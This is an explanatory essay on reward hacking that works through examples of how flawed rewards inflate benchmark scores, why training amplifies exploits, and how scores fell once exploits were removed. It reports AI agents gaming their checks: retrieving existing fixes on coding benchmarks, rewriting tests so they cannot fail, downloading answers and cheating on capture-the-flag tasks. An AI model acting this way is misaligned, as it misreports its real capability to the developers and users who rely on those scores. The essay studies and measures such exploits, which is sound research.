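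The same inequalities limit both brackets. Since F(a) is at least F(b), the headline must fall by at least X(b), the reward the honest policy would have collected from the exploit anyway, and the real gain is at most X(a) − X(b). An exploit that can add only a little reward can therefore do only a little damage, measured in reward. This is limited reassurance, because Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one and noted that all their examples violate that assumption.

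Fixing a reward flaw can lower the score even when the flaw did no damage. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The proxy ranks every policy correctly, so removing the constant lowers the headline score by the full amount the exploit added, with no real gain. Potential-shaped bonuses can work the same way, since *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that adding them does not change which policy is best. The damage comes from exploits that raise some policies' scores more than others'.

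### Two agents and an exit

In the constructed example of the stranding bonus, one policy controls two agents, and the benchmark scores it on their summed reward. Each agent that gets out earns 10. A flawed extra term, a relative reward in an otherwise sensible formula, adds 8 when one agent gets out and the other is left behind.

Suppose a stranding policy gets exactly one agent out 95% of the time and otherwise gets nobody out. A cooperating policy gets both out 70% of the time and otherwise neither. Suppose also that stranding is the best policy under the faulty reward and cooperating the best under the corrected one. Their faulty scores are

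F(a) = 0.95 × (10 + 8) = 17.1

F(b) = 0.70 × (10 + 10) = 14.0

| Policy | Faulty score | Corrected score | Exploit payment | Agents out per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranding (a) | 17.1 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| Cooperating (b) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0 | 1.40 |

Successful training on the faulty reward produces the stranding policy, which scores 17.1 on the benchmark. After the designers remove the bonus and retrain, the score falls to 14, a drop of 3.1 points or 18%, although the number of agents freed per episode rises by 47%. The exploit had contributed 7.6 points to the original score. The new policy makes up 4.5 of them by freeing 0.45 more agents per episode, at 10 points each, which leaves the drop of 3.1.

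Re-scoring lowers the headline score from 17.1 to 9.5 without changing the policy. In the recordings, one agent still leaves and the other stays behind. Re-running the policy would also give about 9.5, because a trained policy does not adjust its behaviour to a new scoring formula. Getting the second agent to leave requires retraining.

A designer could easily miss this flaw by comparing outcomes, because getting both agents out scores 20 and stranding one scores only 18. Stranding has the higher average because it succeeds more often. If cooperation succeeded more than 85.5% of the time, its average under the faulty formula would exceed stranding's 17.1, and the best policy would cooperate despite the bonus. The same formula can therefore become harmful as the intended task gets harder.

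The size of the fall is also a poor guide to the harm. With the two policies held fixed, only the bonus varies here:

| Bonus | Original headline | Headline after retraining | Fall | Exploit payment | Extra agents freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.00 | 14.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 14.25 | 14.00 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 17.10 | 14.00 | 3.10 | 7.60 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 20.90 | 14.00 | 6.90 | 11.40 | 0.45 |

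Stranding becomes the best policy once the bonus exceeds about 4.74. Above that, the behaviour is equally bad whatever the bonus, and retraining always frees 0.45 more agents. But with a bonus of 5, the correction lowers the headline score only from 14.25 to 14, and a reader would probably conclude that the flaw had been trivial.

In this example the cooperating policy never collects the bonus, so C(b) and F(b) are equal. A less reliable rescue policy would sometimes collect it by accident. Suppose the best honest policy gets both agents out 50% of the time, exactly one out 30% of the time, and neither out 20% of the time. Its corrected score is 13 and its faulty score is 15.4, so every inequality is strict: 9.5 < 13 < 15.4 < 17.1. The headline score now falls by 4.1 and the real gain is 3.5, which again add up to 7.6.

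The score is inflated by 7.6 whether or not this counts as reward hacking, which depends on the definition. Switching from cooperating to stranding raises the faulty score and lowers the corrected one, so the pair of rewards is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Under the definition in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the answer depends on the reference policy. If that is an untrained policy that frees 0.3 agents per episode, stranding scores higher than it on the corrected reward, so no hacking has occurred.

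### Passes and fails

For language-model agents the score is usually a pass rate, and the arithmetic is simpler. Let h be the share of tasks the agent passes honestly and u the share of unearned passes. The original score is h + u. Once designers close the exploit, the agent has to attempt those tasks in the intended way, and it succeeds on some fraction q of them. The new score is

h + qu

If an agent has 40% honest passes and 20% unearned ones, and q is 0.25, fixing the exploit lowers its score from 60% to 45%. Re-scoring the old runs would give 40%, because it removes all the unearned passes without letting the agent retry the tasks. The 20 points from the exploit are again the sum of the fall (15 points) and the real gain (5 points).

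The gain here needs no retraining. A language-model agent often chooses its approach based on what it finds in its environment, so the same model can look for a leaked answer when there is one and write its own solution when there is none. Re-running can therefore recover honest passes. The stranding policy, at least as described, cannot adapt this way and would go on stranding.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* calls the unearned share of all passes the integrity gap. In the notation here it is u / (h + u), or one third in the example. When the exploit is closed, the score's relative fall is (1 − q) times the integrity gap. In the example this is three quarters of a third, or one quarter, which takes the score from 60 to 45. If q is close to 1, closing the exploit barely lowers the score, even if the integrity gap is large.

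The available evidence about q varies a great deal. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of one model, Opus 4.8 Max, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. In 63% of its passes, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of deriving one. According to gmagazine, Cursor's figures show the score falling from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor sealed off the project history and restricted internet access. That makes u about 54.9 points and h about 32.2, so q is roughly 0.74. The model could apparently have solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it retrieved. From the two scores alone, a reader would have guessed that only about one pass in six was unearned.

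In one case from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, q was much lower. The task was to reconstruct a digital description of an industrial robot, and three models had each passed by downloading the original description. The researchers blocked network access and gave each model three new attempts, and one of the nine attempts succeeded.

The same paper also compares two OpenAI models on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 71 tasks with a confirmed violation, while GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed violations and passed only 8 fewer tasks. This small gap is weak evidence of what the earlier model could have done honestly, because the later model may simply be better at programming and the researchers did not make the two test configurations equal. The gap is therefore not a reliable basis for setting q at nearly 0.9.

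The formula also assumes that tasks the model passed honestly still pass after the repair. If blocking the internet removes documentation that honest solutions relied on, some of those tasks will fail and the new score can drop below h. In Cursor's case, that would make the true q higher than 0.74, since more of the remaining 73% would have to come from tasks the model had previously looked up.

Some benchmarks measure something close to h directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds text games with detectable exploits and reports both a hack-free win rate and a hack rate. The hack rate differs from u because it counts a series of consecutive games as hacked if the agent triggered an exploit in any one of them, whether or not it won that game.

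### What the gap measure measures

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* proposes a single number for score inflation, the "Mislead gap":

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score an agent got through a shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without that shortcut. The paper calculates G only where there is a defensible comparison score. That score can come from a rerun after a targeted repair, an experiment that removes the shortcut, a paired comparison reported by the benchmark's developers, or a matched baseline. Without one, an audit can establish that a shortcut affected the score, but not by how much.

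This restriction is sensible, but the permitted comparisons do not all measure the same thing. If S_intended comes from re-scoring the exploiting run, G is F(a) − C(a), the full amount the exploit added to that run's score. If it comes from an agent that attempted the task as intended, G is closer to F(a) − C(b), the drop in the headline score. For the stranding policy, G would be 7.6 by the first method and 3.1 by the second. For the pass-rate example, it would be 20 points by the first and 15 by the second.

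The five gaps in the paper, all on a scale from 0 to 1, include both kinds. The largest, 1.00, comes from re-scoring. An agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the requested summary, and received full marks for an empty submission. Once the grader checked for a valid submission, the score fell to zero. The entire original score came from an exploit, although the agent had not pursued one.

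Another gap, 0.621, comes from a test of causal discovery, in which a program must infer from data which variables influence which others. The data generator always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. The gap of 0.447 comes from a benchmark of scientific research questions. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the remaining runs averaged 0.403. Because the two averages come from different runs, this gap is closer to a fall in the headline score, and it probably understates how much of the copied answers' score was unearned. The last two gaps, 0.835 and 0.859, come from paired scores from the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench.

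The paper presents these as individual cases, not as averages for any benchmark. They would be misleading as averages because an exploit had clearly worked in each one.

Wahi suggests subtracting the gap that the starting policy already had. If two untrained agents strand each other by accident in 10% of episodes, they collect 0.8 points of bonus. Training would then account for 6.8 of the trained policy's 7.6 points.

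### Where the inequalities break

Policies a and b are the best possible policies, which training often fails to find. Skalse and colleagues describe convergence to worse policies as a well-known problem in reinforcement learning. If retraining goes badly, C(a) ≤ C(b) can fail. For example, a new policy that cooperates successfully only 40% of the time scores 8, less than the 9.5 from re-scoring the stranding policy, so the repair seems to have made things worse. The identity still holds because it is algebra: 7.6 = 9.1 − 1.5. If the original training went badly instead, F(b) ≤ F(a) can fail. A policy that strands its partner only half the time scores 9, and retraining then raises the headline score to 14.

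Failures of this size do happen. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) trained pairs of simulated chefs who have to cooperate. With the best added reward it tested, the average return was 168.0. Without the added module, the average was 101.9 because two of the training runs produced almost nothing. Anyone who retrained once and got one of those two runs would have published a score near zero.

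The same study shows that repairing a reward can ruin learning by changing how the reward is divided among agents. When the researchers kept the team's total reward the same but gave the credit for intermediate steps only to the chef who performed them, the return collapsed to 0.4. The only chef who could supply ingredients stopped supplying them once it had no share in the credit.

Chance can also reverse the order of measured scores, because the inequalities concern expected scores and a benchmark reports averages over a limited number of episodes. With 100 episodes for each policy, the fall of 3.1 in the stranding example has a standard error of about 1.0. With ten episodes, the standard error is about 3.2, as large as the fall.

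**An exploit that helped exploration.** A bonus that rewards the wrong behaviour sometimes also leads the agent to the right one. In slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 case in which a learner rewarded for driving towards its goal exploited the reward by going in circles. If designers remove such a shaping reward without replacing it, the learner may never find the goal, and C(a) ≤ C(b) can fail by a wide margin.

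The bird that searches for worms is an extreme case. If someone had treated its bonus for neglected actions as a flaw and removed it before retraining, the number of worms eaten would have fallen by a factor of more than 8,000. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without computational limits would gain nothing from a separate guiding reward. The first inequality describes such an agent, but real agents have computational limits.

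*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports a similar failure. Without an exploration bonus, the agent learned to avoid falls, let the clock run out and never reached the goal. The paper attributes this to a lack of experience rather than an inability to learn. A low score after a correction can therefore mean that the old bonus had been helping the agent explore as well as inflating its score.

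Designers who find a stranding bonus may replace it with a penalty for stranding. The new headline score is then lower than C(b) and can fall below C(a). For example, the clumsier rescue policy leaves one agent behind 30% of the time and has a corrected score of 13. A penalty of 20 for each stranding takes off 6 points, which leaves a headline score of 7. That is lower than the stranding policy's re-scored 9.5, although the rescue policy frees more agents per episode (1.3 versus 0.95).

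A harsher penalty can also change the behaviour. At 50 points per stranding, the rescue policy would average −2, so keeping both agents inside and scoring 0 would be better. The agent that avoided falls by no longer trying to reach its goal made the same kind of retreat.

If the re-scored number also includes the penalty, the order is restored, but the drop in score no longer measures the bonus alone. With a penalty of 8 and the original cooperating policy, the stranding policy's re-scored result is 1.9, which is 15.2 below 17.1. That difference is twice what the bonus added to the score, because half of it comes from the new penalty.

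Suppose the designers remove the bonus and also raise the award from 10 to 20 points per agent. The cooperating policy now scores 28, so the headline score rises by 10.9 even though the exploit has been removed. Ng and colleagues' result applies here because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy the same. The first inequality therefore still holds with both scores on the new scale, as does the third with both on the old one. C(b) ≤ F(b) fails because it compares scores on different scales. For the same reason, Wahi warns that the gap changes with the proxy's units and should not be used to compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration.

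A faulty reward can also give good work too low a score. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes software tests so specific that they could reject correct fixes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* found a task whose inconsistent configuration could force a score of zero whatever the agent did. In such cases X is negative for some policies, and C(b) ≤ F(b) can fail. The retrained score may then exceed the original, or upward and downward errors may cancel.

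A small numerical model by Wahi illustrates the second possibility. It has five possible outputs, each with a true reward and a proxy reward. One proxy gives its highest reward, 0.90, to an output whose true reward is 0. The best output has a true reward of 0.90 but a proxy reward of only 0.85. If designers corrected the proxy and the system switched to the best output, the headline score would stay at 0.90 while the true reward rose from 0 to 0.90.

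## Why training finds the exploit and enlarges it

A policy can come to depend on a flaw that nobody pointed out and that it almost never encountered before training, partly because each update makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. People then add to the effect when they use the same faulty score to choose which trained policy to publish. The inequalities for corrected scores do not explain this process, because they start from the best policy under each reward.

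### From accident to habit

An untrained policy acts roughly at random, so one of its episodes may eventually trigger the exploit and earn an unusually high return. The update then makes the actions in that episode slightly more probable. The next batch tends to contain a few more such episodes, which also beat the average, so the next update raises their probability again. Other behaviours, even good ones, become less probable because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

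Biologists describe this kind of growth with the replicator equation. If pᵢ is the probability of behaviour i, rᵢ its average return and r̄ the average return of the whole policy, then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sums this up as "Grow what is above average" and cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin linking the equation to a simple learning rule with very small steps. With only two behaviours, an exploit of probability p and an honest alternative, the equation is simpler in terms of the log-odds L = ln(p / (1 − p)):

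dL/dt = r_exploit − r_honest

L rises by the same amount with each update as long as the difference in returns stays constant. Suppose an exploit worth 8 points occurs in one episode in 1,000, and each update raises L by 0.1.

| Updates | Episodes with the exploit | Average exploit payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.008 |
| 23 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 46 | 9% | 0.7 |
| 69 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 92 | 91% | 7.3 |
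| 115 | 99% | 7.9 |

The exploit adds almost nothing to the score for the first 46 updates, and most of the increase comes in the next 46. On a training curve this would look like a sudden improvement in skill.

A designer who tested the benchmark with a random policy and a hand-written one would probably miss the flaw. The random policy gains 0.008 points per episode from it, and the hand-written policy gains nothing unless its author thought of the exploit. Neither policy changes in response to the reward.

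According to the equation, an exploit that starts with a chance of 1 in a million per episode needs only twice as many updates to reach half of all episodes as one that starts at 1 in 1,000. But real training may never come across the rarer exploit. In 100 batches of 256 episodes, the more common one is almost certain to appear, while the rarer one has only a 2.5% chance of appearing. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events, can therefore end in very different behaviour.

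The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a version of the equation on language models. The researchers fitted one learning constant to a single run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The researchers also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using the same constant and only measurements from before reinforcement learning began.

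An exploit's advantage can change during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small language models learned to solve programming problems in a setting where they could rewrite the tests. For about the first ten updates they often rewrote them, but their own solutions failed the new tests and received little reward, so they went back to trying to solve the problems. From about update 25 they began writing tests that could not fail, and this behaviour dominated the rest of training. Someone who checked the models at update 20 could have concluded that the problem had gone away.

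### Why the honest route loses ground

The intended task usually takes more skill than the exploit, so a policy that is still learning gets less reward from attempting the task than from using the exploit. In the stranding example, suppose one agent has learned to leave reliably on its own, and the pair now tries leaving together. At first, both agents get out 30% of the time, only one gets out 40% of the time, and neither gets out 30% of the time.

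These attempts average 10 points under the corrected reward, slightly more than the 9.5 for stranding, so training would encourage them. The faulty reward gives them an average of 13.2 but gives stranding 17.1, so training suppresses them. The agents then get no practice at leaving together and never reach the 70% success rate that would have given them 14 points.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in language models. Surface features that score well, such as extra length, are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training makes the model more likely to produce them.

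An exploit does not have to yield more reward than doing the task as intended, as a small experiment with a cleaning robot shows. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) placed the robot in a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one patch at a time, or hide a patch under a rug with a single action. The proxy reward is the number of squares that a cheap sensor does not detect as dirty, with a maximum of 24. The true reward is the number of patches delivered to the bin.

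Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, and the one that delivered dirt averaged 23.9 and 3.6. Covering dirt therefore scores almost the same on the proxy as delivering it, but is much easier to discover. Random actions soon cover some dirt, whereas a delivery requires the robot to reach the dirt, pick it up, reach the bin and drop it there.

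A neural network trained for 500 episodes on the proxy alone, with some extra guidance towards dirt and the bin, earned a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. It had covered two patches and delivered none. Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying any at the end of an episode. This constrained agent also earned a proxy reward of 23 but delivered two of the four patches. A benchmark that published only the proxy reward would have ranked the two agents as equal.

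The experiment is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the improvement. The constrained agent trained for 800 episodes and also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest delivery, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the program overwrote the demonstrations partway through, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent. Both agents trained on a single layout. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. A sensor reading of 23 means three patches no longer read as dirty, but Osei counts only two for the proxy-only agent.

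An exploit can ruin training even when solving the task would earn more reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned up to 0.75 extra reward per episode for relieving simulated needs, which they could do by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. They solved the task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added an action that reset the needs directly.

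The agents could have earned at least 1.46 by solving the task, about twice what they got. They probably failed because picking up the key and opening the door brought little further reward once the needs had been reset, so they lost the signal that had been leading them to the goal. Their actions stayed close to random, and Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, which is a safer claim than that they learned to tamper. In the setting where Metoyer tested a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action, all 20 runs solved the task again.

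### More capable agents and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) often found that more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, even though beginners may fall for exploits because the intended task is hard. They built nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each faulty reward, using neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the policies on the intended reward.

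| Environment | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
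| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic case, the policy controlled cars joining a highway. The aim was to shorten commutes, but the reward was average speed. Policies with small networks merged their cars, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

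Pan and colleagues call such sudden shifts phase transitions. The stranding example shows how a gradual gain in skill could cause one. Suppose cooperation succeeds 70% of the time at every network size and earns an average of 14 points, while stranding succeeds more often as networks get larger. Stranding earns more once it succeeds more than 77.8% of the time. A policy that would succeed at stranding 77% of the time still scores higher by cooperating, which frees 1.40 agents per episode. At 79%, it scores higher by stranding, which frees 0.79. Its faulty score rises from 14.0 to 14.2, while the number of agents freed falls by 44%.

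Besides larger networks, more precise control in the traffic simulation and more accurate infection data in the COVID simulation also tended to lower the true reward. The proxy reward stayed about the same in both. In Riverraid, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward when the formula put too little weight on smooth movement. The table counts this flaw as harmless when networks grow, but it can still do damage as training continues.

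Checking that the faulty reward correlates with the true one would have given little protection. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes for each policy they checked, and found reward hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive. The measurement covers only the policy's current behaviour, and further training can lead to behaviour for which the two rewards no longer correlate.

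Still, with four of the nine flaws, performance on the intended task did not fall as networks grew larger. When Riverraid agents were rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game, although some agents found a bug that held the plane still. Greater capability therefore makes exploitation more likely only if the flaw offers something that a more capable agent can use.

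Later evidence from language models is suggestive but mixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a related model trained with more reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

Training a language model on many tasks with different checkers may favour a more general habit. A trick that fools one checker raises reward on one kind of task, but working out what the grader rewards could raise it on nearly all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which this reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate, provided the training is varied enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run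 without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it, so it seems too early to treat reward-seeking as a general result of reinforcement learning.

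### The rise and fall of the true reward

Language models often learn from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training optimises a language model too strongly against one. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

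They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its original behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With d as the square root of this divergence, the following formulas fitted the change in gold score:

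Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The first term in each formula is the initial gain, and the second is the growing loss from the proxy's errors. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Beyond each peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

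Larger proxy models and more labels raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. One possible explanation is that Pan and colleagues' larger networks could carry out manoeuvres that the smaller ones could not, whereas both language models could already write the kinds of answers the proxy overrated. Two policy sizes are too few for a firm conclusion.

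Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Another model judged the quality of the answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true gain can be at most

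σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly: squaring the number of comparisons increases it by only about 40%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a scaling law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in performance.

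### Searching against a learned reward

A system can exploit a faulty reward without training on it, if it uses the reward to choose among possible actions. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied this in simulated robots. The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each moment it generates 256 random variations on that policy's plan, looks 20 steps ahead and scores each variation with a reward model learned from preferences. It then executes the first action of a weighted average of the plans. In a gentle search the weights are fairly even, and in a hard search the highest-scoring plans get nearly all the weight.

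Each row of the table gives the average true return for one task. The "perfect scorer" columns show the returns when the planner used the true reward instead of a learned one.

| Task and labels | Imitating policy alone | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah), crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
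| Hopping (Hopper), crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

Harder search with a learned scorer lowered the true return in every row. With human labels, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs and hard search in none, while the imitating policy succeeded in all 10 of its runs. The hopping result is weaker evidence of exploitation because hard search also did badly with the perfect scorer. The robot often fell over beyond the planner's 20-step horizon. On a window-opening task, however, harder search helped at every number of labels. With 2,000 simulated labels, it also became safe on the drawer task, though not on the plate task.

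The usual check on a reward model is to hold back some labelled pairs and see how often the model ranks them correctly. The learned scorers ranked 75 to 97% of these pairs correctly. The scorer trained on human drawer labels had the highest accuracy but the worst result in the table. The person who labelled its 300 pairs had marked 55 as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all the labels with the true order, including those 55, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used the true order for only the other 245 pairs, it never did. The planner's candidate plans resemble one another, so it needs a scorer that can rank close cases.

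Bakshi and Bose prove a bound that explains the failure:

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σₑ · s

Here σₑ is the spread of the scorer's errors across the planner's candidate plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights those plans. The value of s is 0 when the weights are equal and about 16 when the planner picks the single best of 256 plans, so a hard search can greatly magnify small errors. Held-back pairs come from the recorded behaviour, so they do not measure σₑ. The drawer scorer with 500 simulated labels ranked 88% of held-back pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns.

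When the researchers used half of those 500 labels on episodes from the planner itself, the return from hard search rose from 504 to 834. This suggests that a reward should be tested on the behaviour that optimisation produces, because a policy never optimised for high scores will reveal few of the reward's errors.

### Choosing the winner by the faulty score

After training, developers may keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) with the highest score, or publish the best of several runs with different random seeds. Leaderboard readers look at the top entry. These choices all favour the run that gained the most from the exploit.

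Suppose a team trains on the stranding reward. Each run has a 20% chance of finding the stranding policy and otherwise learns to cooperate. The team measures every run over enough episodes to make chance errors negligible, then publishes the run that scores highest under the faulty reward.

| Runs trained | Chance of publishing stranding | Average published score | Average exploit payment | Agents out per episode |
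|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14.6 | 1.5 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 49% | 15.5 | 3.7 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 89% | 16.8 | 6.8 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 17.1 | 7.6 | 0.95 |

A larger budget doesn't make any single training run more likely to find the exploit, but it allows more runs, so the team is more likely to publish one that found it. As the number of runs increases, the published score rises and the number of agents freed falls. In the Q*bert experiment, publishing only the best of the three policies would also have meant publishing the one that found the bug.

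In other benchmarks nearly every entry exploits the flaw a little, and skill and exploitation vary independently. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this case. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the expected share of an entry's lead over the average that comes from real skill is

Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(exploit payment))

If skill has a standard deviation of 1 point across entries and the points gained from the exploit have a standard deviation of 2, skill's share of the score variance is 1/5. An entry 5 points above the average then gets, on average, 1 of those points from skill and 4 from the exploit. Choosing by score still favours skill here, but much less than it would if scores measured only skill. In the stranding example, choosing by score is harmful because the policy that collects the bonus is worse at the intended task.

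Almost all of the highest-scoring answers can be exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined language-model answers with a reward above 0.85. On a coding task, 303 of these answers exploited the reward and 2 were genuine, although exploiting answers reached only 42% of the model's output during training. The split was less extreme for flattery, with 74 exploiting answers and 32 genuine ones.

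Bakshi and Bose tested selection directly by having a learned scorer choose among noisy copies of the imitating policy's action. On the drawer task, taking one noisy action without selection gave a true return of 755. When a scorer trained on 500 pairs chose the best of 16, the return fell to 530. With 2,000 training pairs, selection helped at every number of candidates they tried. Choosing the highest score therefore hurts only when the scorer is poor enough.

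Choosing a run by an outcome measure reverses the effect in the stranding example. If the team trained ten runs and published the one that freed the most agents, it would publish a stranding policy only if all ten had found the exploit, a chance of about one in ten million.

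## What happened to scores when exploits were removed

One of the best-known benchmark repairs was to the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers have used to compare agents since 2013. The games were originally deterministic, so the same moves from the same start always led to the same result. An agent could score well by memorising a long sequence of moves and replaying it without using any input from the screen. This was a reward exploit because the designers wanted agents that respond to what is on the screen.

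*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) removed most of the benefit of memorising action sequences by introducing "sticky actions". At each frame, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This matters only when the agent changes its action. If a memorised sequence needs 20 exactly timed changes, all 20 happen on time in only 0.3% of games (0.75²⁰). After the first delay, the rest of the sequence may no longer fit the situation.

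The Brute is an algorithm that searches for high-scoring sequences of actions and ignores the screen. Its scores collapsed with sticky actions. The scores of DQN, a neural-network agent that chooses its moves from the screen, fell much less. Sticky actions also make the games slightly harder for agents that don't rely on exploits, because they delay reactions, so a small fall in DQN's score doesn't show that it had memorised anything.

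The more recent evidence comes mostly from language-model agents, and its interpretation depends on how researchers obtained the score without the exploit. Re-scoring old runs measures how much of the original score came from the exploit, but not what the agent would have done without it. Researchers can find that out by re-running the agent in a repaired environment. They have to retrain the agent to find out what it learns when the exploit is never rewarded.

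### Re-scoring recorded runs

Cybench is a benchmark of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which an agent must find a secret string, called the flag, by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or analysing files. The challenges come from past competitions, and many contestants have published their solutions online. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models a command line, web-search tools and one attempt at each of 23 challenges. A judge model then read every record, a program searched the records for suspicious patterns, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

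The agents passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. Re-scoring removed 78 passes that showed signs of cheating, which lowered the pass rate to 26.1%. All but one of the models cheated at least once, and the effect on their scores varied widely. Re-scoring left GPT-5.4 with two of its ten passes and GPT-5.5 with 15 of its 19.

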